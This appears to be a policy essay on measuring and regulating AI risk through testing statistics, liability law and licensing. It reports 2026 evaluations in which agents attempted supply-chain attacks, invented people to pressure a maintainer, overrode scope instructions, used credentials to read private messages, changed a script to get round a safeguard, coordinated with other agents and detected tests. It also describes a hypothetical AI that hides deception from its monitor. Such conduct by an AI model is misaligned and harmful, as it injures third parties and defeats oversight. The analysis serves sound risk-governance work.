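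In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that if a tester starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is about even. Laplace's assumption gives almost the same result. After *n* clean trials, the chance that the next *m* will also be clean is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), which is close to one half when *m* equals *n*. For even odds of a billion hours without a failure, the tester would first need to see the program run without failing for about a billion hours, or 114,000 years.

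Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a program that is allowed to fail on only one 10-hour flight in a billion. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), puts the time at more than a million years on one computer and 114 years even on 10,000.

One way round this is to have two teams write the program separately and run both versions. If each fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody could show that the failures were independent without testing the pair for as long as a single program would need. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already found that 27 versions of one program, written separately by different programmers, failed on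 the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Airliners with computerised controls have now flown for well over 100 million hours with a good safety record. But before those hours were flown, an authority had to decide whether passengers could board. It can use other evidence, such as a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, though somebody must still judge how likely the specification is to be wrong. In the table's terms, the proof changes the starting belief, and testing then adds very little to it.

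### Replacing and copying AI models

A developer can test an AI model far more often than anyone could start up a reactor, and a popular model may handle millions of tasks a day, so frequent failures show up quickly. If a model did something seriously wrong on 1 in 10,000 ordinary tasks, its developer could find out within hours, as long as somebody was checking.

An agent's record on ordinary tasks is weak evidence about rare harms. A million well-drafted emails reveal almost nothing about what it would do if it found a hospital's passwords. The relevant trials are the times it has had an opportunity to cause that kind of harm, and there could have been a few dozen of those or none.

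Developers also tend to replace a model before it has been used in many unusual situations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a study of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in late September 2026 and had results for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by the start of December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the December test, in which models tried to break into a simulated company network. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, while both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed.

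The network had no human defenders, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. So the result does not show that they could break into any well-defended company. But a regulator who had relied on Sol's failures to judge the danger from its successors would have been badly wrong, which shows that one model's record can be a very poor guide to the next model.

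An old model's record is probably some evidence about how safe a new one is, but it loses value quickly if models change a lot. Suppose a developer replaces its model every six months, and each replacement halves the value of all earlier experience. A decade without an accident would then be worth about as much as one year without an accident on a single model, because the total is at most six months plus three plus one and a half and so on.

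Copies of a single model create another difficulty, because they share the same weights and therefore the same flaws. When one flaw disables several parts of a power station at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. At Turkey Point in Florida in 1973, all three backup pumps that feed water to the steam generators failed to start automatically, because nobody had installed the fuses in their starting circuits. If the pumps failed independently, each once in 100 attempts, all three would fail together only once in a million attempts.

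If there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden flaw which makes it delete files after a certain software update, a million copies running safely before the update do not reduce that chance, because they would have run safely with or without the flaw. After the update, either every copy is fine or all of them start deleting files on the same day. The rule of three, which assumes that the million runs are independent trials, would put the upper bound on the chance of failure per run at 3 in a million.

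### What evaluators measured in 2026

AISI has counted how often agents do harmful things that nobody asked for. In a July 2026 test described in its *Incident Report*, the institute gave seven models a simulated network to break into and ran the test 122 times. It had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and deliberately left the agents connected to the internet.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 harmful actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

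The overall rate was 8%, but it differed widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, out of its 43 (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol for one out of 35 (3%). The other five models accounted for none in 44 runs between them. If those five share a common rate, it could still be as high as 7% by the rule of three. They averaged only about nine runs each, and nine clean runs cannot rule out a rate of nearly 30% for a single model.

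Even these bounds assume that the runs were independent, and some were not. One agent left public messages with instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. AISI writes that most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and it declines to estimate how likely such behaviour would be in other settings.

The institute then built a simulation of this kind of attack, which let it test models without endangering anybody. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the earlier GPT-5.5. Astra still occasionally carried out an attack after the institute rewrote its instructions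 to say that only certain local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval.

OpenAI ran its own simulation on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks and got the opposite ranking. OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol, which puts Astra's rate at about 1 in 1,600 tasks. The flagged cases included using a service's credentials to read private messages and changing a script to get round a safeguard.

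The two results don't contradict each other. OpenAI used ordinary office work and counted many kinds of misbehaviour, while AISI set a hacking challenge with the filters off and counted completed attacks. But the results don't give a single accident rate for Astra, and which model is safer depends on the task.

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Help Net Security reports that AISI considers this the main limitation of its simulation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined both whether models acting as research assistants in an imaginary AI company would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell such tests from real use. Disguising a test is difficult. In another experiment, an agent that AISI had put in a closed test environment identified the institute by name despite countermeasures.

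### From a simulated rate to a probability of harm

To estimate how often Astra would cause serious harm through a supply-chain attack, a regulator would need at least three more numbers. The first is how many times a year agents get a task in which such an attack would help them. The second is how often the developer's safeguards would miss an attempt. The third is how often malicious code that got through would cause serious damage before somebody removed it.

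Suppose there are 10,000 such tasks a year, the safeguards miss 1 attempt in 100, and 1 successful attack in 100 does serious damage. If Astra behaves in real life as it did in the simulation, the expected number of serious attacks is

10,000 × 0.292 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.29 a year,

or about one every three and a half years. If each of the three invented numbers is ten times too high, the answer is one in about 3,400 years. If each is ten times too low, it is 292 a year. AISI's figure of 29.2% is precise, but it does little to narrow a range that wide.

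Developers could supply some of the missing numbers. They could use their logs to find how often agents encounter tasks like these. They could measure how often the safeguards fail by having testers stage attacks with the safeguards on. Software projects could test their reviewers in the same way, by submitting harmless code that looks malicious. The realism of the simulation is harder to check, although a developer could compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour on similar tasks in real use.

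The multiplication itself may also be wrong, because it assumes that the safeguards and the reviewers fail independently. A model that is good at disguising malicious code could deceive both, just as the missing fuses stopped all three pumps. The probability of getting past both would then be close to the probability of getting past one.

The NRC can calculate how close a reactor came to disaster because it has a model of each plant and decades of data on how often pumps and generators fail. Nobody has an equivalent model for an AI agent operating freely on the internet. AISI's July incident was a near miss by any ordinary standard, and AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. But it could not say whether the chance of serious harm was 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. Its later simulation drew on incidents that had already happened, and AISI acknowledges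 that finding new kinds of failure is still an unsolved technical problem.

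## When does liability make a firm careful enough?

Society wants a firm to minimise *x* + *p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A firm that worries only about lawsuits minimises

*x* + *q* · *p(x)* · min(*h*, *A*)

Here *q* is the chance that the firm has to pay after an accident, *A* is the value of everything it owns, and min(*h*, *A*) is the smaller of the harm and that value. The two formulas are the same if the firm always has to pay and can afford to.

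Suppose a plant has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would do $10 billion of harm. Safety equipment costing $30 million a year would halve that chance. Expected harm would fall from $100 million a year to $50 million, so the equipment is worth buying. But if the firm that owns the plant is worth $1 billion, it can't lose more than $1 billion. Its expected damages would fall only from $10 million to $5 million, and it would be spending $30 million to save $5 million.

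A richer firm has more to lose. At $6 billion of assets, the equipment saves the firm exactly what it costs, and above that the firm gains by buying it. But even a very rich firm won't buy it if courts order the firm to pay after only half of such accidents, because the equipment then saves it only $25 million.

Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a firm with too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause may also take up activities that nobody should. His example is an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. Suppose the plant in our earlier example earns $60 million a year before any spending on safety or damages. Even with the safety equipment, it costs society $80 million a year in care and expected harm, so it should close. But the $1 billion firm skips the equipment, expects to pay $10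 million a year in damages, and keeps the plant open.

The largest frontier developers own far more than $6 billion, so the threat of damages might well make them guard against a $10 billion cyberattack. But the disasters people fear most are larger. An article in Lawfare compares a possible AI-assisted attack on infrastructure with Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and notes that an AI system might help spread a worse virus. A developer with $400 billion could pay at most 2.5% of a $16 trillion loss.

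Both articles add that frontier developers are racing each other, which makes care more expensive for the firm than for society. If $30 million of testing delays a release by a month, and rivals take $100 million of profit in that month, the testing costs the developer $130 million. Most of the $100 million isn't lost to society, because the customers buy a similar model from a rival. But the developer would skip the testing even if it expected to pay for every dollar of harm.

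### Firms that choose to be small

A firm can also reduce how much it stands to lose. If a company with $20 billion runs the plant itself, it buys the equipment and expects to spend $80 million a year, $30 million on care and $50 million on damages. Suppose it moves the plant into a subsidiary with $1 billion, and the law doesn't let victims collect from the parent. The subsidiary skips the equipment and expects to pay $10 million a year in damages. The move saves the company an expected $70 million a year and doubles the risk to the plant's neighbours.

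The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins looked for this behaviour in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990). They studied American industries between 1967 and 1980, when firms faced growing liability for diseases that workers developed long after exposure to dangerous substances. The number of small firms grew faster in the more hazardous industries. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that the wish to escape liability had raised the number of small firms by roughly a fifth. The delay in illness would have made liability easier to escape, because a small firm could pay out its profits and close before anyone sued.

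The study infers the motive from the pattern, which could have other causes. For example, some safety rules of the period were lighter for small employers, which would also have favoured small firms in dangerous trades. Still, the incentive is clear enough that a legislature increasing liability should expect some firms to respond to it.

A developer can't easily avoid liability by training a frontier model through a shell company with few assets, because training costs too much. It can instead try to pass liability to its customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one large provider's new commercial terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such terms can't stop an injured outsider from suing the developer. But if they also require the customer to reimburse the developer, the cost may fall on a small business that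 can't pay much or change the model.

### Strict liability or negligence?

Negligence can make a firm careful at a lower level of wealth than strict liability can. Suppose courts know that reasonable care means buying the $30 million equipment. Under strict liability, a firm that buys it still pays for the accidents that happen anyway, so it saves only half of its expected damages. Under negligence it saves all of them, because a careful firm owes nothing.

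A firm with $4 billion in assets, for instance, expects to pay $40 million a year in damages if it is careless. Spending $30 million on care would save it the whole $40 million under negligence, but only $20 million under strict liability. Shavell proves that, in general, care rises gradually with the firm's assets under strict liability, while under negligence the firm jumps to the right level of care once its assets reach some amount smaller than the harm.

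| Chance that a firm liable for an accident has to pay | Assets at which strict liability makes the equipment worth buying | Assets at which negligence does |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $6 billion | $3 billion |
| 60% | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| 50% | No amount is enough | $6 billion |
| 30% | No amount is enough | $10 billion |

Even when courts apply negligence perfectly, the firm that buys the equipment pays nothing for the remaining $50 million a year of expected harm, so it has no reason to close a plant that earns less than its full cost to society. Similarly, liability would give a developer that had done all the usual testing little reason to ask whether it should release the model at all.

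The table also assumes that courts know what reasonable care is. If courts require only what other firms in the industry do, and no other firm has bought the equipment, then a firm without it isn't negligent. Even a rich firm would then save nothing by buying the equipment, whereas it would save $50 million under strict liability.

Courts could also make mistakes in individual cases. Suppose they find a firm negligent after 90% of accidents without the equipment and 20% of accidents with it. A firm with ample assets then expects to pay $90 million a year without the equipment and $10 million with it, so it would spend up to $80 million on a precaution that prevents $50 million of harm. But if courts can't tell the difference and find negligence half the time in either case, the equipment saves the firm only $25 million. The firm would save the same amount under strict liability with a 50%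 chance of having to pay, and it would again decline the equipment. Negligence therefore loses the advantage it has in the table if courts can't recognise careful firms.

Frontier AI is closer to this situation than to the one in the table. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that judges and juries have the technical knowledge to assess whether a developer took enough care. Courts could rely on industry standards and expert witnesses, but many leading experts have close professional and social ties to the developers.

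A negligence rule may also discourage a developer from looking for dangers, since an internal report about a risk could be used as evidence against the developer. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require developers to investigate and record risks, treat such records as evidence of care, or impose strict liability for certain harms.

Weil prefers strict liability, partly because it doesn't require courts to decide what counts as reasonable care. He also thinks it encourages developers to look for new safety methods, while negligence requires only established ones. This seems a strong reason to prefer strict liability for AI, because nobody yet knows which precautions would make highly capable models safe. The reason is weaker for a developer that couldn't pay for much of the harm, because that developer would gain little from inventing a better precaution.

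Under present American law, most cases about AI accidents would probably be decided under negligence law. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that developing frontier AI could conceivably count as abnormally dangerous, and so fall under strict liability, since only a few firms do it and the risks could be very large. But courts rarely add to the list of such activities, and they usually don't apply strict liability to a dangerous object once its maker has sold it. Product liability, which is partly strict, could also apply, but most courts that have considered the question don't treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical one.

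A court will generally excuse a developer that could not have foreseen what a criminal did with its model. But developers themselves warn about misuse, which makes it hard for them to call it unforeseeable. States might well still disagree about whether developers should be liable, as they do about whether gun manufacturers should pay for shootings.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Neither rule can make a developer pay for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it. Weil therefore proposes to charge the developer for that risk earlier, when its system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. The developer would pay for the victims' losses plus an additional amount, called *punitive damages*.

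In his example, an AI system runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and it hides this both from its human supervisors and from a second AI that monitors it. A hundred participants become seriously ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

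0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

so each victim receives $20 million in punitive damages in addition to the $100,000. The developer can pay $2 billion, though it could never pay $1 trillion. If it expects such awards, it has a reason to reduce the risk before anything happens.

The figure of $2 billion is right only if every deployment that carries this risk also leads to a successful lawsuit. Suppose only one in ten does, because in the other nine the system harms nobody, or victims never find out why they were hurt. A developer would then expect to pay $200 million for imposing a risk that costs $2 billion. With Shavell's correction for injurers who escape a lawsuit, the award becomes

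$2 billion / 0.1 = $20 billion.

That is $200 million for each participant, or 2,000 times what each one lost. A developer with $5 billion couldn't pay the full award. It would have a one-in-ten chance of losing its $5 billion, so its expected payment would be $500 million, a quarter of the right amount. If only one deployment in a hundred led to a case, the award would have to be $200 billion. As warnings become rarer, the necessary award grows until the developer is judgment-proof again.

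Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if warnings of this kind are unlikely, though he sees no strong reason to think they are. The events of 2026 give his view some support in the case of AI agents that act outside their instructions. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face and did far less damage than a hostile agent with the same abilities might have. The support is weaker for biological weapons, because a terrorist could make one with a model's help without causing any smaller harm first.

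A lawsuit also needs a victim who has lost something. The maintainer who refused an agent's malicious code during AISI's July test had no loss to sue over, and the public suffered no radiation damage from the Browns Ferry fire. Weil's proposal would not cover near misses like these, although they are often the most useful evidence of danger.

A developer might also find ways to prevent the small harms without reducing the large risk. In the drug trial, the developer could have a nurse call every participant to check that they had really agreed. This would stop the deception and avoid a lawsuit, but the system would be just as willing to deceive people when it could do more harm. Weil acknowledges this possibility too, and again sees no strong reason to expect it.

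It is unclear how a jury would arrive at 0.2%, and the award depends heavily on that figure. If one expert estimated the risk at 0.2% and another at 0.002%, the award would be $2 billion or $20 million, depending on which expert the jury believed. Weil replies that any policy to reduce AI risk depends on a similar estimate, even if nobody states it, and that a jury has an advantage over a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. He is right that regulators can't avoid the problem. Random mistakes by juries would also matter fairly little, since a developer responds to the average award it expects. But if juries usually made the same mistake, such as thinking that an AI system that had been caught once was harmless, developers would pay too little in case after case.

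American law presents more immediate obstacles. Weil notes that courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and that they hesitate to award a large multiple of the victim's loss. In his example the multiple is 200. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court wrote that few awards much above nine times the loss would be constitutional. But in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), it had upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm.

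A more serious problem for Weil is *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), in which the Supreme Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. Nearly all of Weil's $2 billion is for a risk to people outside the lawsuit. He argues that state courts or legislatures could adopt his reform. They could drop the malice requirement, but they can't override the Court's reading of the Constitution.

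### Slow courts, optimistic developers and lost benefits

Weil was responding to van der Merwe and colleagues, who think liability should support regulation and fill the gap until regulation exists. They write that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for an enormous harm because full liability seems unfair to them, so a developer may owe less than the harm even if it could pay in full. Some harms, such as AI-assisted interference in an election, do not easily count as injury or property damage. Weil accepts that liability can't deal with election interference.

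They also worry about delay. A lawsuit can take years or even decades, and most claims end in a settlement that creates no new law. Weil agrees that judges may be too slow, and wants legislatures to set the rules in advance. Developers would then expect to pay damages, and would change their behaviour before anyone had won a case. This answers the objection only if legislatures act, and getting them to act is also the difficulty with regulation.

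Liability leaves each developer to judge its own risk, and the most optimistic one may release the most dangerous models. Suppose three companies could each earn $50 million by releasing the same kind of model. One puts the expected harm at $10 million, another at $60 million and the third at $200 million. Only the first would release it, even if the third has the best estimate. A safety standard would apply to all three whatever they believed. Weil would make developers buy liability insurance, so that a more cautious company, the insurer, has to agree to the risk. That would help if insurers judged the risk well, but a developer could look for the most optimistic insurer.

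The disagreement about innovation depends on who receives the benefits of AI. Suppose a model would earn its developer $40 million, give users and others another $100 million of benefits that they don't pay for, and cause $60 million of expected harm. Society would gain $80 million from its release. But a developer that had to pay for the harm would lose $20 million, so it would not release the model. Van der Merwe and colleagues fear this result, particularly under strict liability.

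Weil replies that governments should pay for such benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of letting developers cause harm without paying for it. A $30 million subsidy would be enough to get this model released and would still leave the developer a reason to make it safer. This answer is sound if the subsidy exists and goes to the right models. Weil admits that people can reasonably doubt whether present subsidies do.

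He adds that regulation would slow innovation at least as much for the same gain in safety, because officials know less than developers about which precautions are worth their cost. That is plausible when a developer expects to pay for the harm it does, but less so when a catastrophe would cost more than the developer could pay. The developer may then know the cheapest precaution but have too little reason to take it, while a regulator can require a precaution, even if it is an imperfect one.

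### The liability bills of 2026

American proposals in 2026 ranged from full strict liability to near-immunity. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) as a template for state legislatures. The template declares developing, training and releasing frontier models to be an abnormally dangerous activity, and makes developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The thresholds for deaths, injuries and property damage can each be met cumulatively over twelve months.

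The bill applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run, though a state may change that number. A developer could not defend itself by showing that the model acted on its own or unexpectedly. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could collect the whole amount from any of them, and the developers would then divide the cost. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving any version of the model.

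Under the bill, victims would no longer have to prove what happened inside the developer's laboratory, which the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) calls an impossible burden. They would still have to prove that the AI model caused the harm. In the accident model, the bill mainly raises *q*, the chance that the developer has to pay.

It does less about *A*, the developer's assets. Holding several developers responsible gives victims more money to collect from, and the bill also covers a parent company that manages a developer from day to day. But it exempts passive investors and doesn't require insurance. Weil would use small cases to charge developers for the risk of catastrophe, whereas this bill covers only catastrophes themselves, when developers are least likely to be able to pay. The drug trial would fall far below the bill's thresholds,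 so its participants would have to rely on existing law.

Customers and users would be exempt from the new liability, and a contract requiring them to reimburse the developer would be void. A companion template, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would settle another open question by classifying frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Neither template becomes law unless a legislature passes a version of it.

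The Illinois General Assembly's bill *SB3444* (2026) would protect developers instead. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify for this protection by agreeing to follow certain European Union safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) lists the critical harms as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, at least $1 billion of property damage, and the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

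Under this bill, a developer that was careless but not reckless would owe nothing. In the example of the plant, even the richest firm would not reduce its liability by buying the $30 million equipment, unless a court would consider it reckless to operate without it. For a $1 trillion disaster, the bill might change a developer's incentives only a little, because no developer could pay most of the damages even if it were liable. The bill would have the greatest effect on harms of a few billion dollars, which liability is well suited to prevent because a large developer could pay for them in full.

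A developer that follows demanding rules has a case for protection from liability, because it would otherwise pay both to comply and to defend itself in court. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider conditional protection a possible compromise, but warn that developers would lose the incentive to do more than the rules require. The main condition in Illinois would be publishing documents, which is a weak substitute for taking care.

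PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes OpenAI's support as a change for a company that had mostly opposed restrictive bills. The bill stalled when the state senate returned it to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, and BillTrack50 (2026) still listed that as the last action in July. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current General Assembly ends in January 2027. The legislature did pass another frontier AI bill, which requires annual outside audits. But McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that it gives private citizens no right to sue.

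In Congress, most proposals would increase liability. In March, Republican senator Marsha Blackburn published a draft that would allow claims against developers for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230*, 2026). On 7 October, Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released a House draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (CLAIM Act), which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm done by AI agents (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Easier lawsuits would raise the chance that a developer has to pay damages, but would not increase the amount it is able to pay.

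Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Courts would again have to decide what is reasonable. But Murphy says the heads of AI companies could go to prison, and that threat is just as strong when the company runs out of money. The bill would also let federal and state attorneys general sue to stop attempted hacking before it causes damage.

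None of these federal proposals had become law by early November. Trahan had released hers as a discussion draft, a text circulated for comment before a formal bill. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in that month's elections and will take control in January 2027. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that the party is preparing legislation on company liability and independent testing of advanced models.

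## How can a licence be set when the probability is unknown?

Suppose a developer applies to release a model that would bring society $5 billion of benefits but might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, the regulator should allow the release only if

$5 billion > *p* × $1 trillion,

so the cut-off is 0.5%. One expert puts *p* at 0.01%. On that estimate the expected loss is $100 million, and refusing the licence would cost society $4.9 billion. Another expert puts *p* at 5%, which makes the expected loss $50 billion, ten times the benefit.

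The regulator could average the two estimates, but the result depends mostly on how much weight it gives the pessimist's. If it is 90% sure that the optimist is right, the average is 0.509% and it should refuse the licence, but at 95% the average falls to about 0.26% and it should approve. Few officials could explain to a court why they were 95% sure rather than 90%.

Licensing authorities have therefore looked for ways to decide without settling on a probability. They can make one side prove its case, require particular precautions, or allow a limited release and learn from it.

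### Burdens of proof and lists of precautions

By the rule of three, a developer would need about 600 comparable releases without a catastrophe to prove from experience that *p* is below 0.5%, and the government would need some catastrophes to prove that it is above. Neither has such evidence, so whichever side has to prove its case will lose unless the law accepts weaker evidence. The legislature therefore largely decides the outcome when it assigns the burden of proof.

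American drug law shifted the burden of proof to companies in stages. In 1937, a company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell (Salvador, 2024, *Certified Safe*). It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but the drug could go on sale if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress required trials of safety and effectiveness and kept new drugs off the market until the FDA approved them.

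A single precaution can be easier to justify than a decision about the whole model. Suppose a $5 million test for dangerous biological knowledge lets the developer remove a tenth of the risk. The test prevents $10 million of expected loss on the optimist's estimate and $5 billion on the pessimist's, so both would require it. They would disagree about a precaution that removed the same amount of risk but cost $1 billion.

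But the experts have to agree that the test removes a tenth of the risk. A developer could also take every listed precaution and still have a model too dangerous to release. Ten precautions that each removed a tenth of the remaining risk would lower the pessimist's estimate only from 5% to 1.7%, which is still more than three times the cut-off.

### What drug and nuclear regulators can check

Drug trials measure common harms quite well. International guidelines expect a company to have given a medicine intended for years of use to about 1,500 people, including at least 100 for a full year. If the medicine made 1 user in 50 seriously ill, about 30 of those 1,500 would fall ill, and comparing them with people taking a placebo would help show whether the medicine was the cause.

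The trials can easily miss a rarer harm. If the medicine destroyed the liver of 1 user in 10,000, there would be an 86% chance that nobody in the trials was affected, but about 100 of the first million patients would be. The FDA therefore collects reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers after a drug goes on sale, and since 2007 it has been able to order companies to run further studies.

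Such reports reveal an unusual illness more easily than an increase in a common one. Merck started selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, when a trial of about 2,600 patients showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Heart attacks are so common that a doctor treating one had little reason to suspect a painkiller.

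Drug licensing also keeps useful medicines from patients. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, though critics replied that it had already been falling. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and approvals became faster. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, converted the economic gains from faster approval into years of life and estimated a gain of 140,000 to 310,000 years, against a loss of at most 56,000 from drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe. Slow reviews therefore seem to have done considerable harm. But companies still had to run the trials, so the figures don't show that patients would be better off without the trials.

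The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cannot run trials of reactor meltdowns, so it relies partly on calculation. In 1986 it adopted the goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. As a practical substitute, it uses a core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. An applicant for a licence must satisfy detailed engineering rules, for example on emergency cooling, and the NRC must find that the plant would adequately protect the public, but meeting the numerical goals is not a condition of the licence. Applicants with new designs must also carry out a probabilistic risk assessment.

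An inspector can check that a pump delivers enough water and that the building around the reactor does not leak, but the accident record is too short to check a calculated core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000. The calculation is more useful for comparing two designs, because many of its errors affect both. If a third pump halves the calculated risk, it probably reduces the real risk too, even if both figures are ten times too low.

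These calculations are expensive to prepare and slow to review. NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on its first application. It applied at the end of 2016, and the NRC certified the design in January 2023. But licensing explains only part of the delays in nuclear power. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a licence for two new reactors in 2008 and got it in 2012. The reactors started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, mostly because of construction problems.

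Developers could test an AI model for common harms, such as bad medical advice, in something like a drug trial. For catastrophes they would have to calculate the risk, and they have nothing like the detailed model of a plant that makes this possible for reactors. They also couldn't wait six years for an answer, because a developer that replaces its model every six months would have produced about a dozen more by then.

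### Is it worth waiting?

Suppose the $5 billion of benefits would arrive evenly over five years, and the regulator is 90% sure that the optimist is right. Releasing the model now has an expected value of slightly less than zero, because the expected loss is $5.09 billion. But suppose a year of research would show which expert is right. The delay costs $1 billion of benefits. If the optimist is right, the release is then worth $4 billion minus $0.1 billion, and if the pessimist is right, the regulator refuses. The expected value of waiting is

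0.9 × $3.9 billion = $3.51 billion.

Waiting would be better even if the regulator were 95% sure the optimist was right. Releasing the model at once would then be worth $2.4 billion, and waiting $3.7 billion. The regulator gains from waiting because it can release the model later but can't undo a catastrophe.

Waiting a year for research that reveals nothing would lose $1 billion of benefits. Economists disagree about how fast society should adopt AI largely because they disagree about where the information comes from.

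*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2024) models a technology that makes many industries more productive but may turn out to be dangerous. In the model, a disaster does more damage when more industries use the technology, and some of them cannot go back to the old one. People become less worried as time passes without a disaster, even if few industries have adopted the technology. Under these assumptions, it is best for society to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

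In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans assumes instead that regulators learn about harms from real-world use of AI. Slower adoption would then delay the discovery of problems, so he generally favours faster adoption, especially if society can reverse it.

Gans's assumption fits harms that start small and are easy to notice. Lawyers soon submitted legal cases invented by chatbots to judges, for example, so people discovered the problem without a disaster. The assumption fits an engineered epidemic badly, since the first clear evidence could be the epidemic itself. But waiting alone would also reveal little about that danger, just as the town learned very little from the chemical plant's accident-free years. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for going slowly is strongest when somebody uses the extra time to study the model or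 prepare for an attack.

A staged release is a compromise between the two. Suppose the developer first offers the model to 1% of its customers for a year, and the risk is proportional to the number of users. The expected loss during the trial is about $51 million and the benefit about $10 million. The difference, about $41 million, would be a small price for finding out which expert is right.

The trial is unlikely to reveal this through a catastrophe, though. Even if the pessimist is right, the chance of a catastrophe during the trial is 1% of 5%, or 1 in 2,000. The regulator would have to look for something more frequent, such as attempts by the model to get around its safeguards, and decide beforehand how many would stop the wider release.

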